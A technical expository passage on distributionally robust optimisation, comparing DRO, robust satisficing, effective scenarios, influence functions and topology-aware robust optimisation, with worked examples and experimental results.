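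One rule for choosing the radius requires the ball to contain, with a stated confidence, some distribution for which the true coefficients are the best ones. This need not be the true distribution. For a fixed number of inputs, the radius can then shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of data points. Rules that require the ball to contain the true distribution make the radius shrink like $n^{-1/d}$ with $d$ inputs. With ten inputs, halving the radius takes four times as much data under the first rule and about a thousand times as much under the others.

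These results answer part of Qiao and Peng's criticism, since a method can prepare for absurd distributions and still produce a sensible model. But they also weaken the case that DRO is special. In these linear models, Wasserstein DRO can't beat a well-tuned penalised regression, because the two are the same method. In the experiments of Blanchet and colleagues, their rule performed about as well as cross-validation, the usual way of tuning a penalty on held-out data, without the repeated fitting. The penalty also contains no information about how the data will change, so it shrinks the coefficient on rainfall whether or not rainfall will matter more in the next flood.

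### Average cost against sensitivity

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Is a Multi-Objective Problem*, extend the penalty view to many uncertainty sets. They define worst-case sensitivity as the rate at which a decision's expected cost rises when the set starts to grow from nothing. If $V(\varepsilon, x)$ is the worst-case cost of decision $x$ over a set of size $\varepsilon$, the sensitivity is

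$$S(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{V(\varepsilon, x) - V(0, x)}{g(\varepsilon)},$$

where $g(\varepsilon)$ is $\sqrt\varepsilon$ for smooth f-divergences and $\varepsilon$ for the other sets they study. For a small set, the worst-case cost is then close to the expected cost plus $g(\varepsilon)$ times the sensitivity.

DRO solutions lie near a Pareto frontier, the curve of decisions whose expected cost can't be lowered without raising their sensitivity to changes in the distribution. A modeller can solve the problem for several sizes of ambiguity set, plot the results and choose a point on the curve without forecasting the size of the next shift. The type of ambiguity set determines which measure of sensitivity is plotted.

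| Uncertainty set | Worst-case sensitivity |
|---|---|
| KL or chi-squared ball | A multiple of the standard deviation of the cost |
| CVaR with a mild cap on the weights | Mean cost minus lowest cost |
| Blend of the training distribution and CVaR | CVaR minus mean cost |
| Wasserstein ball | Steepest rise in cost per unit of distance from any record |

The choice of uncertainty set can determine whether DRO recommends a larger or smaller order than ordinary optimisation. Gotoh and colleagues simulated 100 days of demand for a shop, with an average of 10 on most days and 100 on one day in ten. Ordinary optimisation gave an order of 24 units. DRO with a chi-squared ball gave an order of 44, which reduced the losses on days of very high demand. CVaR with weights capped at 1.45 times their original value gave an order of only 18. A mild cap lets the adversary take weight away from the most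 profitable days, and a smaller order makes the shop depend less on those days but makes a surge in demand more expensive.

The Wasserstein ball gave no protection over a wide range of radii. Its sensitivity is the same for every order between the lowest and highest recorded demand, so the robust order is the same as the ordinary one. A modeller who asks for "a robust decision" without saying which errors it should withstand could get any of these orders.

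Robustness can also reduce expected profit. With a smaller chi-squared ball, sensitivity fell 10%, from 211 to 190, while expected profit fell 22%, from 13.2 to 10.3. Gotoh and colleagues don't promise a better average on new data in return. Sensitivity is a slope at zero, so it describes small shifts best. It doesn't predict which shift will occur.

### Performance on one particular target

The bounds of Li and colleagues on the target loss, published in August 2026, cover robust satisficing as well as ERM and Wasserstein DRO. In robust satisficing, the modeller sets an acceptable loss $\tau$, usually a little above the lowest achievable training loss. The method then chooses the decision $x$ with the smallest $k$ for which

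$$\mathbb{E}_P[f(x,z)] \le \tau + k\, d_W(P, \hat P_n) \quad \text{for every distribution } P.$$

Here $f$ is the loss on data $z$, $\hat P_n$ is the training sample and $d_W$ is the Wasserstein distance. The loss may exceed the acceptable level by at most $k$ times the distance from the training data, and the method makes $k$, the fragility, as small as possible. The modeller chooses the acceptable loss instead of a radius, and the bound holds at every distance.

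Li and colleagues bound the excess loss, meaning the loss above the best that any decision could achieve on the target. All three of their bounds therefore include an "environment gap", the best achievable loss on the source minus the best on the target. Adding the best target loss to both sides removes it, and leaves a simpler statement. The expected loss on the target is at most the best source loss, plus a sampling error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, plus two terms that depend on the method:

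| | Sensitivity to the shift | Penalty for robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | $L$ × distance from source to target | None |
| DRO | $L$ × distance from the ball to the target | Largest rise, within the ball, in the loss of the best source decision |
| Robust satisficing | $k$ × distance from source to target | Acceptable training loss minus lowest training loss |

The constant $L$ limits how fast any decision's loss can change with distance, and $k$ is never larger than $L$. DRO reduces the distance that counts, while robust satisficing reduces how much the loss can increase per unit of distance.

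Until the ball reaches the target, a radius of $r$ cuts the sensitivity term by $Lr$ and adds a penalty of at most $Lr$, so the DRO bound is never worse than the ERM bound, apart from the sampling error. It is strictly better only if the best source decision is less sensitive to shifts than $L$ allows, and even then a lower loss isn't guaranteed.

In their worked example, the loss is $|1 - xz|$, the decision $x$ is between 0 and 1, and $z$ is always 1 in the source. ERM chooses $x = 1$ and has no loss on the source. In a ball of radius $r$, the worst-case loss of $x$ is $1 - x(1-r)$. If $r < 1$, this is lowest at $x = 1$, so DRO makes the same choice as ERM. Robust satisficing with a tolerance of 0.6 chooses $x = 0.4$, which has a fragility of 0.4. The table gives the loss for several targets, with the bound in brackets and a DRO radius of 0.5.

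| Value of $z$ on the target | ERM | DRO | Robust satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 0 (0) | 0 (0.5) | 0.6 (0.6) |
| 1.5 | 0.5 (0.5) | 0.5 (0.5) | 0.4 (0.8) |
| 3 | 2 (2) | 2 (2) | 0.2 (1.4) |
| −1 | 2 (2) | 2 (2) | 1.4 (1.4) |

In this example, the DRO bound never beats the ERM bound. Robust satisficing loses 0.6 when nothing shifts but gains a lot when the shift is large. The DRO result depends heavily on the radius, however. Above a radius of 1, DRO switches to $x = 0$, which has a loss of 1 on every target. A modeller who knew the shift would be of size 2 would then halve the ERM loss at $z = 3$ and $z = -1$.

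The choice between DRO and robust satisficing therefore depends partly on what the modeller knows about the shift. If they know its size but not its direction, they can set the DRO radius to that size. The target is then inside the ball, so DRO has no sensitivity term, while robust satisficing still has a positive one. If they know the direction but have to guess the size, the bounds favour robust satisficing when the guess is much too small (at most half the true size, for a fragility of half of $L$). When the guess is right or too large, DRO has no sensitivity term but usually has a larger penalty, and the theory doesn't determine which method is better.

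To test this, Li and colleagues simulated a shop that stocks two products, each with an average demand of 50. A missing unit of product 1 costs 3, a missing unit of product 2 costs 5, and an unsold unit of either costs 1. An unrestricted Wasserstein ball would have given the ERM order here as well, so they allowed only normal distributions with a shifted mean. They first fixed the size of the shift and drew 500 random directions. Overall, DRO had the lowest losses, followed by ERM and then robust satisficing. The advantage of DRO over ERM grew with the size of the shift, but did not appear in every direction.

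DRO achieved this by ordering more of product 2. When demand for product 1 rose instead, the extra stock was of the wrong product, but the savings in the other cases were larger because shortages of product 2 cost more. This is the best illustration in these simulations of the defence of DRO. The target was usually not the worst case, but preparing for the worst case still helped overall because the same precaution guarded against all the expensive mistakes.

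The next test fixed the direction and varied the modeller's guess of the size from a third of the true value to four times it. When demand rose mainly for product 2, both robust methods could beat ERM at low guesses, and robust satisficing could beat DRO. DRO was better than robust satisficing at high guesses, but deteriorated when the guess was far too large. When demand rose mainly for product 1, DRO was at best slightly better than ERM, and both robust methods became worse than ERM as the guess grew.

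A larger simulation had ten shops that order stock in advance and can later transfer goods or place emergency orders at 30 per unit. Demand averaged 20 units per shop in the training data, and true demand was higher by at most about one unit per shop. Both robust methods generally beat ERM when the modeller underestimated this increase, and robust satisficing had the lowest cost when the underestimate was large. When the modeller overestimated the increase, the result depended on the price of advance orders. At 5 per unit, DRO's orders were far too large and it cost much more than either alternative, but at 20 per unit it could beat robust satisficing. Robust satisficing generally had lower costs than DRO in the worst 5% of outcomes.

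### When the worst case is the relevant one

Li and colleagues also analyse shifts that follow the worst-case direction. For these shifts, DRO and robust satisficing have about equal penalties, and the DRO bound is at least as good unless the modeller badly underestimates the size of the shift. They add that real shifts often don't follow this direction. Sometimes, though, people have good reason to expect such a shift or to care about the worst result for its own sake.

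Preparing for the worst case is most clearly useful when an opponent chooses the inputs. Unlike Wald's Nature, a fraudster who studies a bank's detection model looks for its weak points. The worst-case distribution is then a reasonable forecast, provided the uncertainty set matches what the opponent can do. A Wasserstein ball may not match, because it limits the average change to the data and a fraudster can exceed that limit. Fraudsters also want money, so they will prefer a few large undetected payments to many small ones. A loss that counts every missed fraudulent payment equally will therefore direct the training towards the wrong cases.

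The worst result also matters when a provider owes every group an acceptable service, even if the mix of users never changes. Duchi and Namkoong mention speech recognition that works poorly for people with minority accents. These people are using the system now, and a good average doesn't help them. A provider with this duty should reduce the highest group loss, though the earlier problems of irreducible losses and mislabelled records remain.

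A failure too rare to show up in testing can still occur many times in deployment. A failure rate of one in a million produces about a thousand failures in a billion queries, while a test of 10,000 queries has a 99% chance of finding none. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and co-authors (2025) estimate how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour. The largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so they could forecast behaviour for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

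The case for DRO at scale depends on a shift in the distribution. Without a shift, if all failures are equally bad, the model with the lowest average failure rate also has the fewest failures, whether it answers a thousand queries or a billion. But suppose a model fails on one unusual kind of query that makes up a millionth of the source data. If that share rises to one in ten thousand, a billion queries produce 100,000 failures instead of 1,000. This shift has a chi-squared size of only about 0.01. A chi-squared ball of that size would raise the worst-case error of a classifier that errs on 5% of cases to just 7%.

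Small shifts in the distribution can make rare failures many times more common, and a modeller who looks only at the average will barely notice the increase. But a method that reweights the training data can only emphasise failures that the data contain. If a failure occurs once in a million examples, a training set of 100,000 has a 90% chance of containing none.

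## What makes a distribution influential?

Qiao and Peng want training to favour influential distributions, meaning those connected to unseen ones. Nobody can check this connection in advance, so they need a computable substitute. They base it on the hypothesis that the structure among known distributions is a guide to the unseen ones. "Influential" can therefore mean at least four different things, which need separate names.

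| A distribution is | if | What the modeller must know about the target |
|---|---|---|
| Central | it lies close to, or between, the other known distributions | Nothing, but centrality is only useful if new distributions relate to the old ones as the old ones relate to each other |
| Decisive | forbidding it changes the best achievable worst-case loss | Nothing beyond what went into the uncertainty set |
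| Helpful | training on it lowers the loss on the target | How the target's loss responds to changes in the model, which usually takes labelled target data |
| Representative | the target is likely to resemble it | Some target data, or a forecast |

After choosing a measure of distance or an uncertainty set, a modeller can use the training data alone to work out which distributions are central or decisive. The other two properties depend on the target.

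### Central and representative distributions

Of the five storms with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 60 mm of rain, the 30 mm storm is the most central when distance is the difference in rainfall. Its average distance to the five storms, counting itself, is 14 mm, compared with 28 mm for the 60 mm storm. With many groups, a modeller can link similar groups in a graph and look for those that most of the shortest paths pass through (betweenness centrality).

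If the next storm is a random draw from the same population as the last five, a central storm is a good guess at what it will be like. But suppose storms are getting heavier and the next one brings 70 mm. The 60 mm storm, the least central of the five, is then the most representative, because it differs from the next storm by only 10 mm, compared with 40 mm for the 30 mm storm. It also has the highest loss, so the worst-case distribution would be a better guide here than the central one.

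A modeller needs information from outside the training data to find out which storms are representative. Rainfall records from a new town show whether its storms resemble the 60 mm storm, but not whether such storms flood the town.

### Decisive distributions

Operations researchers have a precise definition of a decisive scenario, where a scenario is one possible outcome, such as a level of demand. Bayraksan, Rahimian and Homem-de-Mello (2018), in *Identifying Effective Scenarios in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call a scenario effective if forbidding it changes the optimal value, the lowest worst-case cost that any decision can achieve. To forbid scenario $j$ is to keep only the distributions in the uncertainty set that give it probability zero. If $h_i(x)$ is the cost of decision $x$ in scenario $i$, then $j$ is effective when

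$$\min_{x}\; \max_{p \in \mathcal{U},\; p_j = 0}\; \sum_i p_i h_i(x) \;<\; \min_{x}\; \max_{p \in \mathcal{U}}\; \sum_i p_i h_i(x).$$

The left side can never be larger than the right, because forbidding a scenario only takes options away from the adversary.

Suppose three scenarios cost 1, 2 and 3, each has a nominal probability of one third, and the decision is fixed. Let the uncertainty set be a total variation ball, which limits the share of probability that the adversary may move from one scenario to another. With a radius of one third, the results are:

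| Forbidden scenario | Worst-case probabilities of costs 1, 2 and 3 | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 8/3 |
| Cost 1 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 8/3 |
| Cost 2 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 7/3 |
| Cost 3 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 5/3 |

Forbidding the cheapest scenario changes nothing, because the adversary had already moved all the probability out of it. The middle scenario is effective, although it isn't the costliest. Forbidding it makes the adversary use its whole budget to move the middle scenario's third of the probability, so the cheapest scenario's probability stays unchanged.

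The definition is less informative for small balls. With a radius of 0.3, the adversary could not reduce the probability of any of the three scenarios to zero. A scenario whose probability cannot be reduced to zero counts as effective by definition, so all three would qualify, including the one with the lowest cost.

A scenario's probability in a worst-case distribution does not always show whether the scenario is effective, as Bayraksan and colleagues demonstrate with an inventory problem. A vaccine producer pays 2 per unit and earns 3 for each unit sold. Demand may be 1, 2 or 5 units, with any probabilities. The producer's best guaranteed profit is 1, from making one unit, which always sells. Because this profit is the same at every level of demand, every distribution is a worst case, and the solution in their slides puts half the probability on a demand of 2 and half on a demand of 5.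 Forbidding either or both of these demands does not change the best guaranteed profit. A demand of 1 has zero probability in that solution but is the only effective scenario, because forbidding it lets the producer make two units and guarantee a profit of 2.

Zhou and Bayraksan prove in *Effective Scenarios in Distributionally Robust Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* that, when costs are convex, the worst-case distributions for any one optimal decision can show whether a scenario is effective. The scenario is effective if all of these distributions give it positive probability, and ineffective if all give it zero. Checking one worst-case distribution is therefore enough only when it is the only one. The total variation example has only one, so the first row of the table settles all three cases.

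A variant of their counterexample uses the same three costs and equal probabilities, but with a Wasserstein ball of radius one third in which the distance between two scenarios is the difference in their costs. Any shift of probability towards higher costs that uses the full radius raises the expected cost from 2 to 7/3. If the middle scenario must have probability zero, the adversary can still reach 7/3 by moving its probability to cost 3. If the lowest-cost scenario must have probability zero, moving its probability to cost 2 also gives 7/3. Neither scenario is therefore effective alone, but the pair is effective because the radius is too small for the adversary to remove the probability from both. Whether a scenario is effective thus depends on the kind of ball, and testing scenarios one at a time can miss those that are effective only as a group.

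With a Kullback-Leibler ball, exponential tilting gives every record some weight, so all five storms are effective at temperature 1, even the 10 mm storm with its 1.8% share. For such sets, it is more useful to know how much the optimal value changes than whether it changes.

Planners can use effective scenarios to decide where to collect better data, and a solver can drop scenarios that are jointly ineffective. *Effective Scenarios in Multistage Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) extends the idea to decisions made in stages, using a total variation ball at each stage. A sequence of events, such as a wet spring followed by a hurricane, is effective exactly when each event is effective given the ones before it.

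Zhou and Bayraksan's result applies to Group DRO if each group is treated as a scenario. When the losses are convex, a group whose loss at the robust solution is below the highest gets no weight in any worst-case distribution, so it is ineffective. Effective groups are then all among the worst groups, so the complaint that DRO favours worst groups over influential ones cannot be about this kind of influence.

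Without convexity, a distribution can be influential even if the chosen model has a low loss on it. In the invented table of flood models, DRO picks model B, which has error rates of 22% on heavy rain, 16% on storm surge and 30% on dam failure. If we add a fourth model with error rates of 10%, 40% and 10% on the same groups, DRO still picks B, because the new model's highest error is 40%. But excluding storm surge would lower the best worst-case error from 30% to 10%, even though B does best on storm surge. Neural networks don't have convex losses either, so a group with a low loss could be influential for them too.

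### Helpful distributions

Whether a group is helpful depends on what training on it does to the loss elsewhere. The gradient $\nabla L$ of a loss lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter of the model increases, and a training step moves the parameters against it. After a step of size $\eta$ on group $g$, the loss on the target $T$ is approximately

$$L_T(\theta - \eta \nabla L_g) \;\approx\; L_T(\theta) \;-\; \eta\, \nabla L_T \cdot \nabla L_g.$$

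The inner product of the gradients of a group's loss and the target loss measures their alignment. If it is positive, a small gradient step on the group's loss lowers the target loss, and if it is negative, the step raises it. Some methods use this product to weight the training data of language models.

Suppose a model has two parameters and the target gradient is (1, 0). Dam failures have a high loss and a gradient of (0, 3), while storm surges have a low loss and a gradient of (0.8, 0.2). Group DRO would choose the dam failures because their loss is higher. With a step size of 0.1, however, a step on dam failures leaves the target loss unchanged to first order, because the dot product of the two gradients is zero. A step on storm surges lowers the target loss by 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 to first order.

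A group with high loss can still be helpful, however. If the gradient for dam failures were (1, 3), the same step would lower the target loss by 0.1, more than a step on storm surges would. High-loss groups often have long gradients, which help when they have a large enough component along the target's gradient.

Curvature can also change a loss that is unchanged to first order. If the target loss is $\theta_1 + \tfrac12\theta_2^2$ and $\theta_2$ starts at zero, the gradient is (1, 0) as before. The step on dam failures moves $\theta_2$ to −0.3, which raises the target loss by 0.045.

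An influence function measures the effect of retraining instead of the effect of one step. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought this tool from robust statistics to modern machine learning. Give a training example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. At the old optimum the gradient of the average loss was zero, and the extra weight adds $\epsilon \nabla L(z)$. The parameters shift by some $\Delta$ until the curvature of the training loss balances this, so $H\Delta + \epsilon\nabla L(z) = 0$, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Solving for the shift and multiplying by the test gradient gives the rate at which the test loss changes:

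$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z).$$

A negative value means that extra weight on $z$ lowers the test loss. Averaging the gradient over a group gives the group's influence.

The Hessian can reverse the ranking. Keep the gradients above and suppose

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Retraining with extra weight $\epsilon$ on dam failures now lowers the target loss by $2\epsilon$, while the same extra weight on storm surges lowers it by only $1.2\epsilon$. Dam failures push the second parameter down, and one step on them doesn't help the target. Retraining with more of them does help, because this training loss favours moving the two parameters together, so the rest of the data pull the first parameter down as well.

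Records with high losses also tend to have more influence, whether helpful or harmful. Koh and Liang show that in logistic regression, an example's influence is proportional to the probability the model gave to the wrong label. If the flood model were a logistic regression, that probability would be 98% for the 60 mm storm and 10% for the 10 mm storm.

In two experiments, Koh and Liang distinguished helpful data from data that merely resembled the target. They trained a network on 1,800 photographs to tell dogs from fish. Some of the most helpful images for recognising one fish were photographs of dogs, even though the model represented them very differently from the fish.

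The other experiment predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the other 21, so that three of the remaining four children had been readmitted. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these test children, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. One of the four improved the prediction, and the other three made it worse.

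### How reliable are influence estimates?

Koh and Liang checked their formula by removing one training example at a time and retraining. Predicted and actual changes matched closely for logistic regression on handwritten digits, and had a correlation of 0.86 for a small neural network that hadn't fully converged. They left open how to handle a whole subpopulation, such as the patients of one hospital, because the formula assumes that the model barely changes.

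For robust optimisation, the influence of a subpopulation matters most. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, point out that removing a group can change the model a lot, which makes the first-order influence formula inaccurate. They added a second-order correction, which brought the estimates for linear models closer to the true effects across groups of different sizes and types.

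A newer criticism is that methods for estimating influence often measure different things. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression model on pictures of clothing, a problem simple enough that they could compute the effects accurately. They ranked training examples first by the effect of one training step, then by the effect of re-optimising the model after a tiny change in weights. The two rankings were almost unrelated, as the Hessian example suggests can happen. The ranking also changed when they measured the model's raw score for a label instead of the loss. A claim that a group is influential is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the change to the data, how the model is retrained and which outcome is measured.

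Li, Zhao and colleagues also found that estimates get worse as the change gets larger. The formulas are most accurate for small changes to the weights, but a method that moves most of the weight to one group makes a large change. Recomputing the gradients during training would reduce this error but take more computing time.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test on language models in *Under the Influence*. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and matching models without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. This let them confirm that the full model had learned the construction or fact from those sentences. They then tested whether three influence methods could find the sentences. High-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the construction or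 fact, and the results varied with the method, model size and material.

Some of the examples without the target property may still have helped, since a model can learn a construction from related ones. But the result is a reason not to treat an influence score as proof that training data and target share the property of interest. Sindlinger and colleagues also caution that the underlying measure, the effect of removing one example, depends heavily on randomness in training and can miss the effects of groups of examples. If two storms are near-duplicates, for instance, removing either one barely changes the model, while removing both might change it a lot.

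### Influence without data from the target

All these estimates of helpfulness need a target gradient. Without target data, a modeller can treat one known group as the target and measure how much the others help it, but this again assumes that new groups resemble old ones.

Another option is to measure each example's influence on its own loss. Koh and Liang did this after giving 10% of the emails in a spam data set the wrong label. Checking emails in order of self-influence uncovered the errors faster than checking them in order of loss, highest first. An example that is influential in this sense may well need correcting, and giving it more weight would be a mistake.

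Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function*, use the influence of whole training groups, which they call domains, to judge a finished model. They compute how extra weight on each domain $e$ would change the parameters $\gamma$ of the model's final part, which turns learned features into predictions. Their index is

$$V = \ln \Big\| \operatorname{Cov}_{e}\big( -H_\gamma^{-1} \nabla_\gamma L_e \big) \Big\|_2,$$

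the logarithm of the largest variance, in any direction, of these changes across domains. If the model relies only on features that work equally well everywhere, extra weight on any domain should change it in the same way, and the index is low. A high index suggests that the model uses features whose meaning varies. Ye and colleagues assume that features which are stable across the training domains stay stable in new ones, and they call this assumption necessary.

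They tested the index on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label in the training domains but can mislead in others. For each of two sets of training domains, they trained 400 models at each of five settings with two methods that penalise differences between domains. Among models that were accurate on familiar domains, the index's correlation with accuracy on the worst possible domain was between −0.84 and −0.98. Ordinary accuracy can be a poor guide to worst-case performance on this data set. In one comparison, ERM beat a rival method on each training domain when that domain was held out, but did worse on the worst domain.

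These correlations are strong, but they come from a task in which the digit's shape is stable and its colour isn't, as the method assumes. They are also correlations with worst-case accuracy, so they are not evidence that influence predicts performance on a typical target. The index gives better scores to models for which no domain stands out. It can show that domains pull a model in different directions, but not which domains to favour.

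The evidence from real photographs is weaker. Ye and colleagues trained on three image collections and tested on a fourth:

| | Accuracy on the training collections | Index compared with randomly regrouped data | Accuracy on the new collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83.3% | About the same | 62.8% |
| Mixup (trains on blends of examples) | 84.2% | About the same | 63.9% |
| Group DRO | 80.7% | Higher | 60.2% |
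| Invariant risk minimisation | 45.1% | Not used, because accuracy was too low | 31.3% |

The index correctly indicated that Group DRO would do worse than ERM and Mixup, but accuracy on the training collections already ranked all four methods correctly, so the index did not improve the ranking. Group DRO also ran at default settings, and its accuracy on the new collection had a standard deviation of 2.6 points across runs, as large as its gap to ERM.

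## Does training on influential groups work better than training on the worst ones?

Qiao and Peng measure influence by centrality. Their method, topology-aware robust optimisation (TRO), estimates how close the training groups are to one another, links the close ones in a graph and gives each group a starting weight based on its centrality in the graph. It then trains much as Group DRO does, but with a penalty for moving the weights away from their starting values. The adversary still raises the weight of groups with high losses, so most of the experiments compare worst-case training with a blend of worst-case and influence weighting, and only one tests influence alone.

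### From records to a graph of groups

A modeller who already knows which groups are neighbours, such as which US states share a border, can use that knowledge as the graph. Qiao and Peng call this the physical topology. Otherwise TRO builds a graph from the data, starting from a model trained by ERM. For each record $x_i$ it takes the features $f(x_i)$, a list of numbers that the network computes on its way to a prediction. An ERM model tends to pick up spurious correlations, which are links between inputs and labels that hold only in some groups, and these help to tell the groups apart. The affinity of two records is

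$$K_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|f(x_i)-f(x_j)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

With $\sigma = 1$, records whose features are 0.5 apart have an affinity of 0.78, and records 2 apart have one of 0.02.

TRO next turns the affinities into a random walk. It divides each affinity by the total affinities of both records and rescales every row to add up to one. The result is a matrix $P$, in which $P_{ij}$ is the chance that a walker at record $i$ steps to record $j$. For a group $e$ with $n_e$ records, let $\mathbf{1}_{X_e}$ be the list that has a 1 for each record in the group and a 0 for every other record. Then

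$$\mu_e^{t} = \frac{1}{n_e} P^{t}\, \mathbf{1}_{X_e}$$

gives, for every starting record, the chance that a walk of $t$ steps ends in the group, divided by the group's size. Two groups are close if walks from the same starting points reach them about equally often. Two heavy-rain floods might look alike after a few steps, while a dam failure might look different from both until the walks are long.

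The distance between groups compares these values after 1, 2, 4 and more steps, up to $2^K$:

$$W(X_e, X_{e'}) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \big\| T_k(X_e) - T_k(X_{e'}) \big\|_1.$$

For every scale but the last, $T_k$ is the change in $\mu$ between $2^k$ and $2^{k+1}$ steps, multiplied by a factor that balances short and long range. At the last scale, it is $\mu$ itself. This sum behaves like a Wasserstein distance measured along the shape of the data. Computing it takes time roughly proportional to the number of groups times the number of records, whereas computing the exact distances takes time proportional to the square of the number of groups times the cube of the number of records.

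A graph also needs a rule for which groups to link. The code that Qiao and Peng released links two groups if the distance between them is below a chosen percentile of all the distances, the 80th in one experiment and the 40th in another. The choice of percentile matters because if every pair is linked, no shortest path needs to pass through a third group, so no group is more central than any other.

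### From the graph to starting weights

Betweenness centrality counts how often a group is on the shortest path between two others. Let $\sigma(s,t)$ be the number of shortest paths between groups $s$ and $t$, and $\sigma(s,t\,|\,e)$ the number of those that pass through $e$. Then

$$c_e = \sum_{s,t} \frac{\sigma(s,t\,|\,e)}{\sigma(s,t)}, \qquad p_e = \frac{e^{c_e}}{\sum_{g} e^{c_g}}.$$

The second formula, known as softmax, turns the centralities into starting weights $p_e$ that add up to one. Together these weights are the prior.

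For example, PACS contains images in four styles. When cartoons are the unseen group, the data-driven graph of the other three is a chain, with art paintings between photographs and sketches. Only art lies on the shortest path between two other groups, so it has a centrality of 1 and the others have 0. Softmax then gives art 58% of the starting weight and the others 21% each. Qiao and Peng suggest that art may be central because it combines features of photographs with various styles.

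With a data-driven graph, both $s$ and $t$ are training groups, on the assumption that a group central to the training groups also strongly influences unseen ones. With a physical graph, $s$ is a training group and $t$ is a test group, so TRO uses information about where the test groups are, but none of their data.

### What the penalty does

TRO trains the model by solving

$$\min_\theta \max_q \; \sum_e q_e L_e(\theta) \;-\; \lambda\, \|q - p\|^2,$$

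where $L_e$ is the loss on group $e$, and the weights $q_e$ cannot be negative and must add up to one. The adversary gains by moving weight to groups with high losses and pays for the distance from the prior. (The paper writes only "$\ell_2$ distance", but its reason for the choice, strong convexity, applies to the squared distance, and the released code uses that.) Training alternates between a step that lowers the loss and a step that adjusts the weights. The weight step adds an amount to each weight and then projects the result back to valid weights, whereas Group DRO's usual update multiplies them.

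At the best weights for the adversary, moving a little weight from one group to another brings no gain. As long as no weight becomes negative, this gives

$$q_e = p_e + \frac{L_e - \bar L}{2\lambda},$$

where $\bar L$ is the unweighted mean of the group losses. Suppose three groups have losses 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.7, and the prior is 20%, 50% and 30%. With a penalty strength of 1, the first group gains 0.3/2, or 15 points of weight, the second loses 5 points and the third loses 10.

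| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Weight of group 1 (loss 1.0) | Group 2 (loss 0.6) | Group 3 (loss 0.5) | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 35% | 45% | 20% | 0.72 |
| 10 | 21.5% | 49.5% | 29% | 0.66 |
| No limit (the prior) | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0.65 |

When the strength $\lambda$ is below about 0.15, the adversary puts all the weight on the worst group, so TRO is the same as Group DRO. When $\lambda$ is very high, TRO is ordinary training with fixed weights. These thresholds depend on the scale of the losses, so a modeller has to tune $\lambda$ for each problem. Qiao and Peng tried six values between 0.001 and 100.

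### How TRO did in the experiments

TRO was tested on eight tasks. DG-15 and DG-60 are artificial classification problems with 15 and 60 groups, in which neighbouring groups have similar boundaries between the two classes. Models train on six groups and are tested on the rest. In TPT-48, models use six months of temperatures in a US state to predict the next six. They train on 24 states and are tested on the other 24. In Sen1Floods11, a model marks the flooded area in satellite images. It trains on ten floods and is tested on an eleventh, in Bolivia. Its score is the area that both the model and the true map mark as flooded, divided by the area that at least one of them marks.

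The other three tasks are image collections from the DomainBed benchmark. Each has four groups, which are left out of training one at a time to serve as the unseen group. The groups differ by image style in PACS, by wildlife camera location in Terra and by photograph source in VLCS. The table gives results on the unseen groups, using the data-driven graph. Higher is better except for temperature, where lower is better.

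| Task | ERM | Group DRO | TRO | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DG-15 (accuracy) | 58.0% | 43.2% | 67.9% | 57.9% |
| DG-60 (accuracy) | 76.0% | 79.6% | 90.7% | 86.9% |
| TPT-48, east to west (squared error) | 1.716 | 1.684 | 1.458 | 1.616 |
| TPT-48, north to south (squared error) | 1.426 | 1.356 | 1.129 | 1.194 |
| Sen1Floods11 (overlap) | 0.430 | 0.433 | 0.450 | 0.400 |
| PACS (accuracy) | 85.7% | 84.1% | 86.5% | 86.0% |
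| Terra (accuracy) | 47.2% | 47.0% | 49.0% | 49.3% |
| VLCS (accuracy) | 77.4% | 77.2% | 77.2% | 78.7% |

TRO beat both Group DRO and ERM on seven of the eight tasks. On the eighth, VLCS, it tied with Group DRO and did not beat ERM. Group DRO beat ERM on four of the eight tasks, so these experiments don't show that training on the worst group is generally harmful.

The DG-15 result comes closest to the original complaint. Group DRO gave its highest weight to group 1, the training group farthest from the test groups, while TRO favoured groups 2, 5 and 6, which are connected to the test groups. Group DRO's accuracy was below the 50% expected from random guessing, so what it learned from group 1 was misleading for most of the other groups. Neighbouring groups in DG-15 have similar class boundaries, so the dataset favours any method that uses a correct graph.

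On the north-to-south temperature task, TRO did best in test states far from the training states but poorly in the nearest ones. The strongest competing method was risk extrapolation (REx), which penalises differences between the losses of the training groups. In test states next to a training state, REx had a squared error of 0.487, against 0.855 for TRO. Two steps away, the errors were almost equal, at 0.944 for REx and 0.950 for TRO. Farther away, REx had an error of 2.266 and TRO 1.604.

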